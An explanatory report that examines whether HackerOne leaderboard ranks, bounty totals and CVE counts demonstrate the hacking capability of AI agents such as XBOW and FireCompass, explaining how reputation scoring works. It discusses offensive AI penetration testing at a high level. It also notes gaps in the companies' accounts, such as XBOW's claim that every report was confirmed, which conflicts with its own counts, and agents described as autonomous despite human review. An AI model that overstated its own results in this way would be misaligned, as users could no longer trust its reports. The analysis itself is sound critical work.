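# Bug bounty earnings, leaderboard ranks and CVE counts as evidence of AI hacking capability

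## What are bug bounties, leaderboards and CVEs, and what would hacking capability be?

A bug bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in systems it names. The company HackerOne runs such programmes for other organisations and ranks the people who take part. In June 2025 XBOW, an AI agent from a start-up of the same name, reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. Companies that sell AI hacking agents now cite such ranks, bounty earnings and lists of published vulnerabilities as proof that their agents can hack.

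Some of these claims are stronger than others. HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, confirmed in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) that no company's AI product had led the US board before. The same article reported US$75 million of new funding for XBOW. Two months later, XBOW's agent also led the global board for the second quarter. Waisman (2025), XBOW's head of security, said in *XBOW on HackerOne* that this was "proving AI can match human-level security research". Shinobi (2026), which makes another AI penetration tester (software that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), called HackerOne a "proving ground" after topping a business ranking in August 2026. Companies also use lists of CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, as evidence of capability. In an announcement that appears in Schneier on Security's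 *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), the company AISLE claims credit for 13 of the 14 CVEs assigned in 2025 to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

### The life of a report

Suppose a finder, human or machine, is testing an online shop where the address of the invoice page ends in a customer number. The finder changes the number and sees a stranger's invoice. Security researchers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The application returns the requested record without checking whether the person asking is allowed to see it. The finder then submits a report through the platform with the steps, an explanation of the harm and a proposed severity.

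Who reads a report first depends on what the shop has bought. HackerOne sells a triage service, which checks whether a report is valid and worth acting on. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system reviews the report first, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. If its confidence is high enough, it can ask the finder for more information or close the report. Otherwise it sends the report to HackerOne's validation team, or to a human intake analyst who closes it or passes it on. A validation analyst then checks the evidence, writes a summary with steps to reproduce the flaw, and suggests a severity and an award from the shop's bounty table. So an AI agent's report may go first to another AI, which closes some reports before any person reads them.

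The organisation that owns the system makes the final decision on a report. *HackerOne Process*, the internal handbook of the software company GitLab, tells staff to trust but verify the platform's validation, calculate the severity themselves and only then mark the report as triaged. At the search company Elastic, only reports that pass HackerOne's AI screening go on to the company's own triage, where a person makes the final decision. Elastic estimates that a typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Organisations that do not buy the platform's service do all the checking themselves.

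If the shop accepts the report of the invoice flaw, its engineers fix the flaw, sometimes ask the finder to test the fix, and close the report. According to HackerOne's *Post Submission Guide*, the organisation typically pays once it has confirmed and fixed the flaw, and the finder must not disclose it until the organisation approves.

A report can end in several ways. The table below follows the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States* and applies them to the invoice flaw. It includes "triaged", though that is an open state, because many reports stay there for a long time and companies count them among their successes.

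| Report outcome | Meaning | How the invoice report could get there |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged | The organisation accepts the flaw as real and has passed it on for repair | The shop's engineers see the stranger's invoice too |
| Resolved | The repair is in place | Changing the number now produces an error |
| Duplicate | The organisation already knew, or one repair settles several reports | Another finder reported the same page last week |
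| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | The shop has excluded that website from its programme, or accepts the risk |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw and no security consequence | The finder only ever saw their own invoices |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive or an advertisement | The text is a sales pitch for a scanner |

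Other platforms work in much the same way. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* describes a triage team that forwards a report or closes it for nearly the same reasons.

Duplicate and informative reports are hard to interpret. The finder of a duplicate may have done everything right but reported the flaw after someone else. An informative report may describe a real weakness that the organisation has decided to accept. Even the number of flaws is partly a matter of judgement, as examples in HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* show. In one, four IDOR reports on a single administrative page earn four bounties if each needs its own code change. In another, seven reports of a weakness found across most of a small site earn three full bounties and one discretionary bonus for the rest.

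### Programmes with and without pay, open and closed

A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is a channel for reporting security flaws. It gives finders permission to look for flaws and thanks them for reports, but normally doesn't pay them, though some VDPs send a t-shirt. The permission matters because probing someone else's system is a crime in many countries. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* therefore includes a safe-harbour promise, that the organisation will not take legal action against finders, among the parts of a VDP, along with the scope and the rules for evaluating reports. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* compares bug bounty programmes to professional work and VDPs to volunteer work.

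Either kind can be open to everyone or only to invited finders. According to HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs*, every programme on HackerOne starts private and can stay private indefinitely. Reports to a private programme remain confidential. Invitations limit how many people look for bugs, and the number of reports can rise five- to tenfold when a programme opens to the public. HackerOne bases invitations partly on past work. Shinobi's team, for instance, started with public programmes and received private invitations as it got results.

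HackerOne's leaderboards are based mainly on reputation, a running points total for each reporter that goes up or down with report outcomes and bounties. Visitors can filter the leaderboards by country, period and kind of target, and, since HackerOne separated companies from individuals, by account type. HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* says that the default view shows only individuals and that a business account has one reputation and one entry, however many people or agents work behind it. A rank therefore means little without the board and period it comes from. For example, FireCompass (2026) advertised third place in the United States for its AI agent, and that ranking covered business accounts and web applications for one quarter.

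### Severity

Severity is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do. The finder proposes a level, from none to critical. According to HackerOne's *Severity*, they can choose it by judgement or with a calculator for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few answers about a flaw into a score of up to 10. In version 3 of CVSS, according to Atlassian's *Severity Levels for Security Issues*, a score of 9.0 or above is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

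In one of HackerOne's examples, an app fails to check who is at the other end of its encrypted connection. An attacker must be on the same network as the victim but needs no account, special conditions or help from the victim. The attacker can then read and alter the traffic but can't shut the app down. The version 3.1 formula adds a term for the damage (5.18 here) to a term for the ease of attack (2.84) and rounds up to 8.1, which is rated high. If the rater changes only the attack's complexity, from low to high, the second term drops to 1.62 and the score to 6.8, which is rated medium.

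That one answer is often debatable. Under HackerOne's standards, organisations should treat the attack in the invoice flaw as complex if the customer numbers are long random strings, unless the report shows a reliable way of obtaining them. Organisations may also rate a flaw above its CVSS score when the business harm is worse than the score suggests, so a flaw that leaks several users' passport numbers counts as critical whatever its CVSS score. Organisations can opt out of these standards and write their own exceptions.

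### CVEs, the organisations that assign them, and GitHub's identifiers

A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, in the form CVE-year-number. For example, CVE-2025-15467 is a memory error in the part of OpenSSL that reads a certain message format. Software suppliers, makers of security scanners and the administrators who install repairs use the identifier to be sure they are talking about the same flaw. The identifier doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is. At a forum in July 2026, whose notes the CVE Program (2026) published, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether anyone should repair it first. The year in the identifier can also differ from the year of publication. OpenSSL announced twelve flaws on 27 January 2026, and ten of them have 2025 numbers.

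CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign these identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* limit each CNA to a stated scope, which for a software supplier is often its own products. Other CNAs are research groups or coordinators, and a few CNAs of last resort have broader scopes that cover what the others do not. Version 4.0 of the rules, in force from August 2024, gave the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign a CVE. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) calls this a right of first refusal, and the CNA that holds it is often the supplier of the faulty product. A finder therefore normally requests a CVE rather than issuing one, and a person reviews the flaw before the record appears.

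GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, gives security advisories their own identifiers, called GHSAs (for GitHub Security Advisory), which are separate from CVEs. It assigns one, written as GHSA followed by three groups of four characters, whenever someone creates an advisory on its site or its database imports one from another source. GHSA records are more specific than CVE records about which versions of an open-source package have the flaw. GitHub is also a CNA, so it can issue both identifiers. According to Radical Notion's *What is a GHSA (GitHub Security Advisory)?*, many flaws have both, but some get a GHSA before a CVE or never get a CVE.

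### Six parts of hacking capability

Bug bounties, leaderboards and CVEs were designed to get flaws repaired, reward the finders and give the flaws names, not to measure AI systems. "Hacking capability" covers several abilities. Someone who wants to use an AI agent, or fears one, would need to know at least six things: the range of flaws it finds, how difficult they are, how often its attempts succeed, whether it can exploit flaws as well as find them, how much human help it needs, and what it costs to run.

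One part of hacking capability is range, the variety of flaws a hacker can find. In many web flaws, an application mistakes an attacker's input for a command. Others lie in the business logic, where each step works as designed but taking the steps in a certain order lets someone do what the owner never intended. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, published in the summer of XBOW's rise, Prins said that an AI has great trouble with business-logic flaws because it must understand what the application is for. A year later, Shinobi reported the opposite. An agent that finds only the first kind of flaw could still find many of them, so a long list of findings doesn't by itself show range.

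A flaw's difficulty is how much insight it takes to find. It is easy to confuse with severity, but severity ratings record harm and are little guide to difficulty. A forgotten administrator page with no password may be critical, yet finding it takes almost no insight. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop in 2025 that the flaws AI hacking tools find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm.

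Measuring an agent's reliability requires knowing how many attempts it made as well as how many succeeded. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, told CyberScoop that its agent works to a time budget and that more than 100 attempts at a task is a sign that engineers should adjust the system. The organisation that receives the report sees the same valid flaw whether the agent took one attempt or ninety to find it. De Moor put the agent's false positives, the candidate findings that turn out to be wrong, at between 0 and 10 percent depending on the type of flaw. That figure measures precision rather than reliability, because it leaves out every attempt that found nothing.

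Exploiting a flaw means using it to steal data, take over a machine, or move on to other machines. Bounty hunters have to demonstrate some of this. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how a headless browser visits the target page to confirm that the agent's planted script ran. But HackerOne's standards require finders to stop testing as soon as a flaw exposes sensitive personal data. Finders who come across leaked credentials may log in only once and must log out immediately. The resulting record therefore doesn't show whether an agent could have gone much further.

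XBOW describes its agent as needing no human input. According to de Moor, though, people choose the target, sometimes supply credentials, and validate the findings at the end, because HackerOne requires a human check of AI reports. Shinobi's staff entered each programme's restrictions, created accounts where necessary, verified every finding by hand and reworked the reports before submission. The testing in between may well be autonomous, but the company's account gets public credit for the human work too.

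Whether an ability matters in practice to a defender or a criminal depends on its cost. De Moor said XBOW's agent earned less in bounties in 2025 than it cost to run. FireCompass says it reached its leaderboard ranks a year later on a compute budget of about $5,000 a month, excluding salaries.

A single system can be strong in one of these parts and weak in another. In 2025 researchers at UC Berkeley had AI models look for flaws in 188 open-source codebases. The models found 17 new ones, including 15 zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. But NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reports that they found only around 2 percent of the total flaws. A company with such an agent could publish a list of 15 genuine zero-days, which would be strong evidence that the agent can find new flaws. A customer who relied on the same agent to check one program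 would probably be left with most of its flaws. To interpret a leaderboard rank, a bounty total or a CVE count, we need to know which of the six parts it tracks.

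## How is a HackerOne rank calculated?

HackerOne's main leaderboard sorts accounts by reputation, which is made up of points that accounts gain and lose. HackerOne designed the points to deal with bad reports. According to its *Introducing Reputation*, Facebook's security staff evaluated more than 20 invalid reports for every valid one, and on average only 19 percent of the reports to HackerOne's own programmes were valid. The company blamed a minority of researchers who sent in guesses, hoping to get lucky. Reputation rewards people whose reports are usually worth reading, and when an account's reputation falls, the platform limits how many reports the account can submit.

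According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, the points measure "how likely your finding is to be immediately relevant and actionable". A security team can use them to decide whose report to open first, but they don't measure how hard the bugs were to find.

### Points for the outcome of a report

An account starts with 100 points and can't fall below zero. Each report then adds or subtracts points according to its outcome.

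| Report outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate, sent before the organisation resolved the original report | +2 |
| Duplicate, sent after the organisation resolved the original but before it became public | 0 |
| Informative | 0 |
| Not applicable, but withdrawn by the finder | 0 |
| Not applicable | -5 |
| Duplicate of a not applicable report, or of a report that was already public | -5 |
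| Spam | -10 |

HackerOne awards the seven points at triage, before the flaw is repaired. It takes them back if the organisation closes the report in any state other than resolved, so a report can raise a rank temporarily. Each collaborator on a report gets the full seven points. Finders also get two points for retesting a repair.

At this stage, a report of a harmless-looking test page earns the same seven points as a report of a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole server. Severity affects reputation only indirectly, through the bounty.

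### Points for the bounty

A paid report earns a second set of points. HackerOne sorts the bounty into one of four levels based on how it compares with the programme's mean bounty and on the standard deviation, which measures how widely the programme's bounties spread around that mean.

| Size of the bounty | Bonus | Total with the +7 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one standard deviation above the mean | +50 | 57 |
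| Above the mean, by less than that | +25 | 32 |
| At the mean, or up to one standard deviation below it | +15 | 22 |
| More than one standard deviation below the mean | +10 | 17 |

Suppose a small online shop pays an average bounty of $200, with a standard deviation of $150, and a large software company pays an average of $5,000, with a standard deviation of $4,000. A $350 bounty from the shop earns the top bonus, for a total of 57 points, while a $4,000 bounty from the software company earns 22 points because it is below that company's average. This method is useful because it puts programmes with very different budgets on one scale, so the most serious flaw in a small shop counts as much as the most serious flaw at a bank. But if the software company's systems are also better defended, a hunter who tests them does harder work and gets fewer points for it.

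The bonus also has a ceiling. GitHub (2026), which takes reports through HackerOne, announced an invitation-only tier that pays $1,000 for a low-severity finding, $7,500 for a medium one, $20,000 for a high one and $30,000 or more for a critical one. Suppose that tier pays ten low, six medium, three high and one critical bounty, with the critical one at $30,000. The mean is then $7,250 and the standard deviation about $8,400. The high and critical findings are all above the top threshold and earn 57 points each, although the critical one pays $10,000 more. A bounty more than one standard deviation below the mean would have to be negative, so the low findings get the +15 bonus and earn 22 points each. The critical finding pays 30 times as much as a low one but earns 2.6 times as many points.

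A programme's first ten bounties all get the lowest bonus, whatever their size, and HackerOne recalculates the points once the programme has paid ten. Discretionary payments that a programme labels as a "bonus" earn no reputation. These rules have changed. In an older copy of HackerOne's *Reputation*, the first ten bounties earned +15 each. Originally, a report earned its seven points only when it was resolved. *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, which describes another revision, says the changes would not apply retroactively, so an old account's total can mix points from several sets of rules.

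### Many small findings against a few large ones

Four accepted reports with the lowest bonus earn 4 × 17 = 68 points, more than the 57 points for one report with the highest bonus. With the second-lowest bonus, three reports are enough, because 3 × 22 = 66.

The effect is larger over a whole quarter. Imagine a hunter, human or machine, who sends in 100 reports. Organisations accept 30 of them and pay the lowest bonus level on each. Another 25 are duplicates at +2, 40 are informative, and 5 are not applicable. The total is

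30 × 17 + 25 × 2 + 40 × 0 − 5 × 5 = 510 + 50 + 0 − 25 = 535 points.

A second hunter submits ten reports, each among the best its programme has ever received, and earns 57 points for each, or 570 in total. The two hunters would probably rank close together on the main board, though the second hunter's work is far more impressive.

The penalties do little to change this. One accepted report at the lowest bonus earns two more points than three not applicable reports lose, so an account gains reputation as long as organisations accept about 23 percent of its reports, even if they reject all the others as not applicable. Informative reports take organisations time to read but lose the finder no points.

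A high total is therefore good evidence that an account has produced many valid reports in the period. Someone outside the company had to accept each one, and a tool that produced only plausible but invalid reports would lose points. Like any long list of findings, though, a high total is weak evidence that the bugs were varied or difficult to find.

### Signal and Impact

HackerOne introduced reputation in October 2014 and soon conceded, in *Expanding Reputation*, that the points "occasionally obscured quality over quantity". It added two averages to show how an account had earned its points.

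Signal is the average reputation per report, from -10 to 7, counting only the points for report outcomes. An account whose reports are all spam scores -10, and one whose reports are all accepted scores 7. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50, counting only the bounty bonuses. According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, the platform calculates Signal only for accounts with more than three closed reports, and Impact only for those with more than three bounties. In HackerOne's example, Alice and Bob both have 141 points, but Bob had more bad reports and smaller bounties. His Signal is 2.09 and his Impact 9.5, while Alice's are 4.6 and 15.83.

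The same averages separate the two hunters above. The hunter with ten excellent reports has a Signal of 7 and an Impact of 50. The hunter with 100 reports has an Impact of only 10. Their Signal, though, is surprisingly good. HackerOne leaves duplicate and informative reports out of the calculation, so 65 of the 100 reports disappear. That leaves 30 accepted reports and 5 not applicable ones:

(30 × 7 − 5 × 5) ÷ 35 = 185 ÷ 35 ≈ 5.3.

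Organisations accepted fewer than a third of the reports, yet the hunter has a Signal of 5.3 out of 7. If all 100 reports counted, their Signal would be 2.35. The exclusions are fair to people who report a real flaw a day late, but they let a hunter have a high Signal even when many of their reports led to nothing.

Signal works better as a filter against junk reports, which is how organisations use it. After a surge of poor reports over the winter holidays, Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0 to report a flaw in it (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). For an account with no reports marked as spam, a Signal of 1.0 means that organisations accepted exactly half of the reports that count towards it.

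Impact is the more useful of the two for judging an AI agent, because it shows how large the agent's bounties were compared with what the same programmes usually pay. The "reputation score" of around 17 that CyberScoop reported for XBOW was almost certainly its Impact, because new accounts start with a reputation of 100. An Impact of 17 is just above the +15 that HackerOne gives for a bounty at or somewhat below a programme's mean.

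Average Signal and Impact scores don't affect the order of the main board. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the "Highest Reputation" board ranks by reputation alone, although HackerOne wrote in *Hacking in the Age of AI* that its updated leaderboard would "still prioritize quality through the Signal and Impact metrics". Visitors have to check those two scores themselves.

### The 90-day board

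HackerOne does have one ranking that builds in quality. According to HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard*, it covers the last 90 days, updates every morning and orders accounts by this score:

Reputation × Signal percentile × Impact percentile.

An account's percentile is the share of eligible accounts it beats. Suppose the hunter with 100 reports is at the 60th percentile for Signal and the 20th for Impact, and the hunter with ten reports is at the 95th and 99th. If both earned all their points within the 90 days, their scores are 535 × 0.60 × 0.20 ≈ 64 and 570 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 536. The hunter with ten reports has more than eight times the other's score, although the two were almost level on the main board.

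An account appears on the leaderboard only if it has gained reputation, has a Signal of at least zero and has not violated the code of conduct. If every report is either accepted or marked not applicable, a Signal of zero requires an acceptance rate of about 42 percent, so a hunter with a 23 percent acceptance rate would not qualify.

HackerOne built this board to hand out invitations to private programmes. Long explained in *Introducing The 90 day Hacker Leaderboard and Revamped Invitations* that the company wanted newcomers and returning hackers to have a fair chance against people who had accumulated points for years. The higher an account ranks, the more likely it is to receive each invitation. In HackerOne's simplified example with four hackers, the first has a 40 percent chance and the last 10 percent. A good rank therefore brings access to programmes that fewer people can test, where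 someone else is less likely to have already reported the same flaw. Some of an account's later success will come from that access.

The 90-day board would be better evidence of skill, but the best-known AI claim is based on a different board. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins specified that XBOW climbed to the top of the US leaderboard "measured by reputation".

### Did unpaid reports count in mid-2025?

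A rank built on reports to vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs) would be weaker evidence of hacking ability than one built on paid reports, because no organisation has paid for the findings. HackerOne's current rules don't make entirely clear whether VDP reports earn points. They present the points table as applying to bug bounty programmes and time-limited programmes called Challenges, which suggests that VDP reports earn none. But they also specifically exclude reports to Essential VDPs, the free version of HackerOne's service for organisations new to vulnerability disclosure, which suggests that reports to other VDPs may count.

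In mid-2025, however, reports to at least some VDPs almost certainly did earn points. HackerOne's *October 2024 Changelog* (2024) introduced a filter that ranks accounts by reputation from bug bounty programmes, from VDPs or from both together. In summer 2025, Prins described the leaderboards as currently distinguishing between the two kinds of programme. HackerOne's description of the boards still listed a VDP ranking after the company began separating individuals from groups in August 2025. A ranking by VDP reputation would make no sense if VDP reports earned no reputation. The exclusion of Essential VDPs may already have applied in mid-2025, but HackerOne's rules give no date for it.

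An accepted VDP report could earn seven points for its outcome but none for a bounty, so nine such reports (63 points) outscored one report with the top bonus. VDP reports did not affect Impact, which covers only programmes that pay. Interpreting a rank from that period therefore requires knowing whether it comes from the bounty filter or the combined view.

Bugcrowd went further and stopped awarding points for VDP reports. Researchers "hungry for points" had submitted large numbers of reports to its public VDPs. Some submitted flaws they knew others had already reported, because duplicates earned points too. Several organisations closed their VDPs to the public or paused them.

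### Many boards, and who is on them

HackerOne used to rank hackers only by total reputation, which favoured veterans. When it introduced quarterly boards, it described newcomers as having little chance against hackers with more than 10,000 points. The leaderboard now resets every three months, and visitors can also view yearly and all-time rankings.

HackerOne has several other rankings besides those for a country or a kind of target. One counts only reputation from high and critical reports. Others each cover one of eight categories of weakness, such as injection or broken access control. An "Up and Comers" board lists hackers who submitted their first valid report within the last 90 days. Other boards rank hackers by upvotes or by points in HackerOne's training puzzles, which don't involve reports on real systems.

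The meaning of a first place can depend on the board. The country boards list only hackers who have selected a country in their profile, so the top account in the United States is first only among those that chose to appear there. Filters can also be combined, and each one removes competitors. The third place that FireCompass advertised for its agent depended on four filters, and a company can advertise whichever combination ranks it highest. A quarterly rank also depends on how many points other hackers earn that quarter, so the same score could come first in one quarter and tenth in another.

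The account-type filter affects AI companies the most. HackerOne announced on 5 August 2025 that its leaderboard would distinguish individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives". Hackers had complained about being compared with XBOW, and Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW "is a company, it's not just one person", with several people and venture funding behind it. HackerOne has since replaced the collectives with business accounts. Its stated reason is that comparing individuals directly with teams could be unfair or unclear.

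The division depends on legal status, regardless of who or what does the hacking. Under HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), an account is commercial if it belongs to a company, acts on a company's behalf or receives outside pay for its work on the platform. Someone who sets up a company merely to receive their own bounties remains an individual. HackerOne has no separate registration for AI agents, so a lone hacker running an AI agent appears among the individuals, while a firm of ten human testers appears among the businesses. First place on the business board therefore doesn't show that an AI beat human hackers, or even other AIs.

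The split also makes ranks from different years hard to compare. XBOW's first places came before it, when its agent competed with both individuals and companies, whereas Shinobi ranked first among businesses only. Since May 2026, HackerOne's commercial terms have barred companies from using its name in press releases without written approval and from implying that HackerOne has certified them.

### Other ways to count

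Rankings on other platforms also depend heavily on how the platform awards points. Intigriti's *Leaderboard, reputation and streak* describes a system that awards 5 points for a low-severity finding, 20 for a medium, 25 for a high, 40 for a critical and 50 for an exceptional one. A duplicate earns a fifth of the original's points, and invalid reports don't lower a researcher's score. If two researchers tie, the one with the most severe submission in the last 90 days ranks higher.

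HackenProof's *Points Guide* bases points on both severity and bounties. A resolved report earns 10 points for low severity, 30 for medium, 50 for high and 100 for critical, and the platform adds one point for every $100 of bounties. Informative reports earn 2 points and duplicates 5. Hackers can also earn up to 80 points by filling in their profile, including 30 for an avatar, the same as for a medium-severity report.

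From July 2026, Microsoft, which runs its own programmes, ranks the researchers on its annual most valuable list by bounty money instead of points (Microsoft, *From points to payouts*, 2026). It considers the size of an award a clearer signal of impact. It had used points to recognise reports on products that paid no bounties, but most of its products now pay them.

The table applies these systems to the two hunters, assuming that the 30 accepted reports and the originals of the 25 duplicates are low severity and that the ten excellent reports are all critical. The payouts are based on GitHub's rates for its invitation-only tier.

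| Way of counting | 100 reports, 30 accepted | Ten critical findings |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne reputation | 535 | 570 |
| Intigriti points | 175 | 400 |
| HackenProof points, before bounties | 480 | 1,000 |
| Bounty money at GitHub's rates | $30,000 | $300,000 |

The second hunter scores 7 percent higher than the first on HackerOne and about twice as high on Intigriti and HackenProof, and earns ten times as much money. HackerOne uses steeper weights in its *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*, which gives researchers software licences and merchandise. There, a medium-severity report earns 15 points and a low one earns 3. On the reputation board, where AI companies claim their ranks, a medium-severity report outscores a low one only if it falls into a higher bounty level.

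## What did the AI systems that ranked highly submit, and how serious was it?

XBOW and FireCompass have each published how organisations responded to their agents' reports, but most of the reports themselves are private. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups*, points out that outsiders can't look up exact numbers for XBOW. The main evidence is therefore what the companies chose to publish, though HackerOne's rules and statistics provide a check on it.

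### XBOW's 2025 run

XBOW's engineers first tested their agent on hacking puzzles and on open-source programs whose source code it could read. On HackerOne, like any other hacker, it saw live websites only from the outside. Prins's *Welcome, Hackbots* quotes the company's account of an early trial there, which began in September 2024. Over about three months, the agent's 65 reports included 20 critical findings, and XBOW reached 11th place in the United States.

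XBOW's agent had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by 24 June 2025, when the company announced that the agent ranked first. According to XBOW, organisations had resolved 130 of them and triaged another 303, for a total of 433 accepted reports. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable, and had yet to decide on 158. These numbers add up to 1,044, so about 15 reports are missing from the breakdown.

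Organisations had accepted 41 percent of the listed reports, or 49 percent of those that had an outcome. Both figures are above the platform-wide share of findings confirmed as exploitable, which HackerOne (2026) put at about 25 percent and described as steady, although "confirmed exploitable" may be a stricter test than "accepted".

XBOW also claimed in its announcement that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue that needed action. This conflicts with the company's own counts, which list 245 reports as informative or not applicable. XBOW explained that many of the informative reports described flaws excluded by a programme's policy, such as those in third-party software. Those flaws may well have been real, but the organisations didn't want reports about them. XBOW's staff withdrew most of the 36 not applicable reports, which avoids the five-point penalty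 under HackerOne's current rules.

Most of the 303 triaged reports came from VDPs that had acknowledged the flaw but not resolved it. These reports may have decided XBOW's rank. Suppose all 303 came from VDPs, and all 130 resolved reports earned bounties with an average bonus of 17 points. Under the current rules, the run would be worth about 5,650 points, and the 303 unpaid reports would supply 2,121 of them, more than a third. Jacobs (2025), in *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard*, reported that XBOW's reputation was nearly 25 percent higher than that of its closest human competitor, so losing a fifth of its points would have erased its lead.

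So XBOW might not have led a US board that counted only paying programmes. The estimate is rough, because some of the triaged reports came from paying programmes and the competitor may have had unpaid reports too. The counts also cover XBOW's whole time on the platform, while the board covered a single quarter.

XBOW also published severity ratings for the 90 days before the announcement: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These total 885 reports, about twice the 433 that organisations had accepted over the whole run. Even if the 885 included every accepted report, every undecided one and the 15 or so missing ones, at least about 280 must have been judged duplicates, informative or not applicable.

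According to XBOW, the programme owners assigned these ratings. But a high rating is poor evidence of a serious flaw if the owner then closed the report as informative. The published figures are consistent with the owners having accepted all, some or none of the 296 reports rated critical or high.

The share of critical findings also fell as the agent's output grew, from 31 percent in the early trial (20 of 65) to 6 percent in the last 90 days (54 of 885). Over the same period XBOW rose from 11th place to first.

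### FireCompass's 2026 run

FireCompass (2026) ran its agent on HackerOne from April to July 2026 and submitted 150 reports in the second quarter. Organisations accepted 19, with 13 triaged and 6 resolved. They marked 58 as duplicates, 49 as informative and 6 as not applicable, and 18 were still open when the company counted. The agent ranked third for web applications that quarter among business accounts in the United States.

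That rank required few points under HackerOne's rules. If all 19 accepted reports earned the highest bounty bonus, they were worth 19 × 57 = 1,083 points, and the duplicates added at most 58 × 2 = 116, for a quarterly total of at most about 1,200. If the accepted reports earned the more ordinary +15 bonus, the total was 534. XBOW's outcomes in 2025 would be worth up to 3,447 points before any bounties, and its agent competed with individuals as well as companies.

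FireCompass also advertised second place for "Highest Critical Reputation", ahead of XBOW. It recorded that rank on 17 July, 17 days into a new quarter in which its agent had submitted seven critical and ten high-severity reports. XBOW had stopped competing for rank by then. Waisman wrote in August 2025 that the company was "no longer focused on climbing the leaderboard". FireCompass's place above XBOW is therefore weak evidence of which agent is better.

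The table compares the two runs. The percentages for XBOW's outcomes are shares of the 1,044 reports in its breakdown.

| | XBOW, to June 2025 | FireCompass, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | First in the US, individuals and companies together | Third in the US, business accounts, web applications |
| Reports submitted | Nearly 1,060 | 150 |
| Triaged or resolved | 433 (41%) | 19 (13%) |
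| Duplicate | 208 (20%) | 58 (39%) |
| Informative | 209 (20%) | 49 (33%) |
| Not applicable | 36 (3%) | 6 (4%) |
| Still open | 158 (15%) | 18 (12%) |
| Rated critical or high | 296 of 885 (33%) | 65 of 101 (64%) |
| Rated medium or low | 589 of 885 (67%) | 36 of 101 (36%) |
| Most points possible for outcomes, before bounties | 3,447 | 249 |

XBOW's staff helped sort out programme rules and reviewed every report before submission. At FireCompass, people working one shift a day checked that each candidate finding was exploitable and in scope before filing it.

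The gap between the acceptance rates, 41 percent against 13, is hard to interpret. Many of XBOW's accepted reports went to VDPs, which may accept reports more readily than programmes that have to pay for them. XBOW's account also had a longer history, while FireCompass was a newcomer. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025), a study of how bug bounty programmes judge reports, found that reporters with a high reputation get better outcomes than those with a low one, even when their reports are nearly identical. Programmes may therefore have been more sceptical of some of FireCompass's reports.

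XBOW's acceptance rate also varied greatly between programmes. A commenter in the Hacker News thread about XBOW's announcement checked the agent's profile and found that 22 of its 24 closed reports to Disney were valid, compared with 3 of 43 to AT&T. Other commenters said that Disney paid no bounties and that AT&T's rules excluded many more kinds of flaw.

### A claim without figures

HACKBOX, another maker of automated penetration-testing software, claims in its press release *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026) that HACKBOX.AI took first place in HackerOne's "monthly overall rankings for the fourth quarter of 2025". The release doesn't give the number of reports, their outcomes, severity ratings or points. It also leaves out the country, the kind of target and whether the board covered individuals or businesses.

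The period the ranking covers is unclear, because HackerOne's main leaderboard resets every three months and it isn't obvious what a monthly ranking for a quarter would be. The release describes the ranking as an evaluation of discovery ability, report quality and "overall engagement", which doesn't match how HackerOne calculates reputation. If the claim is true, organisations accepted at least some of the agent's reports, but we don't know whether they accepted ten or a thousand, or whether any described a serious flaw.

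### Were these mostly minor findings?

The main criticism of XBOW's rank was that its agent had collected many small findings. Prins told CyberScoop in 2025 that some hackers earn a living from many small bugs and others from a few critical ones, and that XBOW resembled the first group. He cited its score of around 17, apparently on HackerOne's Impact scale, as a sign that it focused on low- and medium-severity flaws. He said tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact.

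The score does support him on paid reports. Each bounty earns a bonus of 10, 15, 25 or 50 points. With an average of 17, at most 17.5 percent of XBOW's bounties can have earned the top bonus, even if all the others earned the lowest. So at least four in five of its paid findings were less than outstanding by the standards of the programmes that paid for them. But Impact doesn't count reports that earned no bounty, and most of XBOW's accepted reports probably earned none.

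Two thirds of XBOW's rated reports were medium or low, as Prins said, but so are most reports from human hackers. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), organisations received 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025, of which 23,700 (28 percent) were critical or high. XBOW's figure was 33 percent. The comparison is skewed in XBOW's favour, because its ratings include reports that organisations didn't accept. Even so, there is no sign that its findings were less serious than usual for the platform.

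The 33 percent is hard to reconcile with the low Impact score, since programmes normally pay more for severe flaws. A likely explanation is that many of the critical and high ratings belonged to reports that went to VDPs or that nobody accepted.

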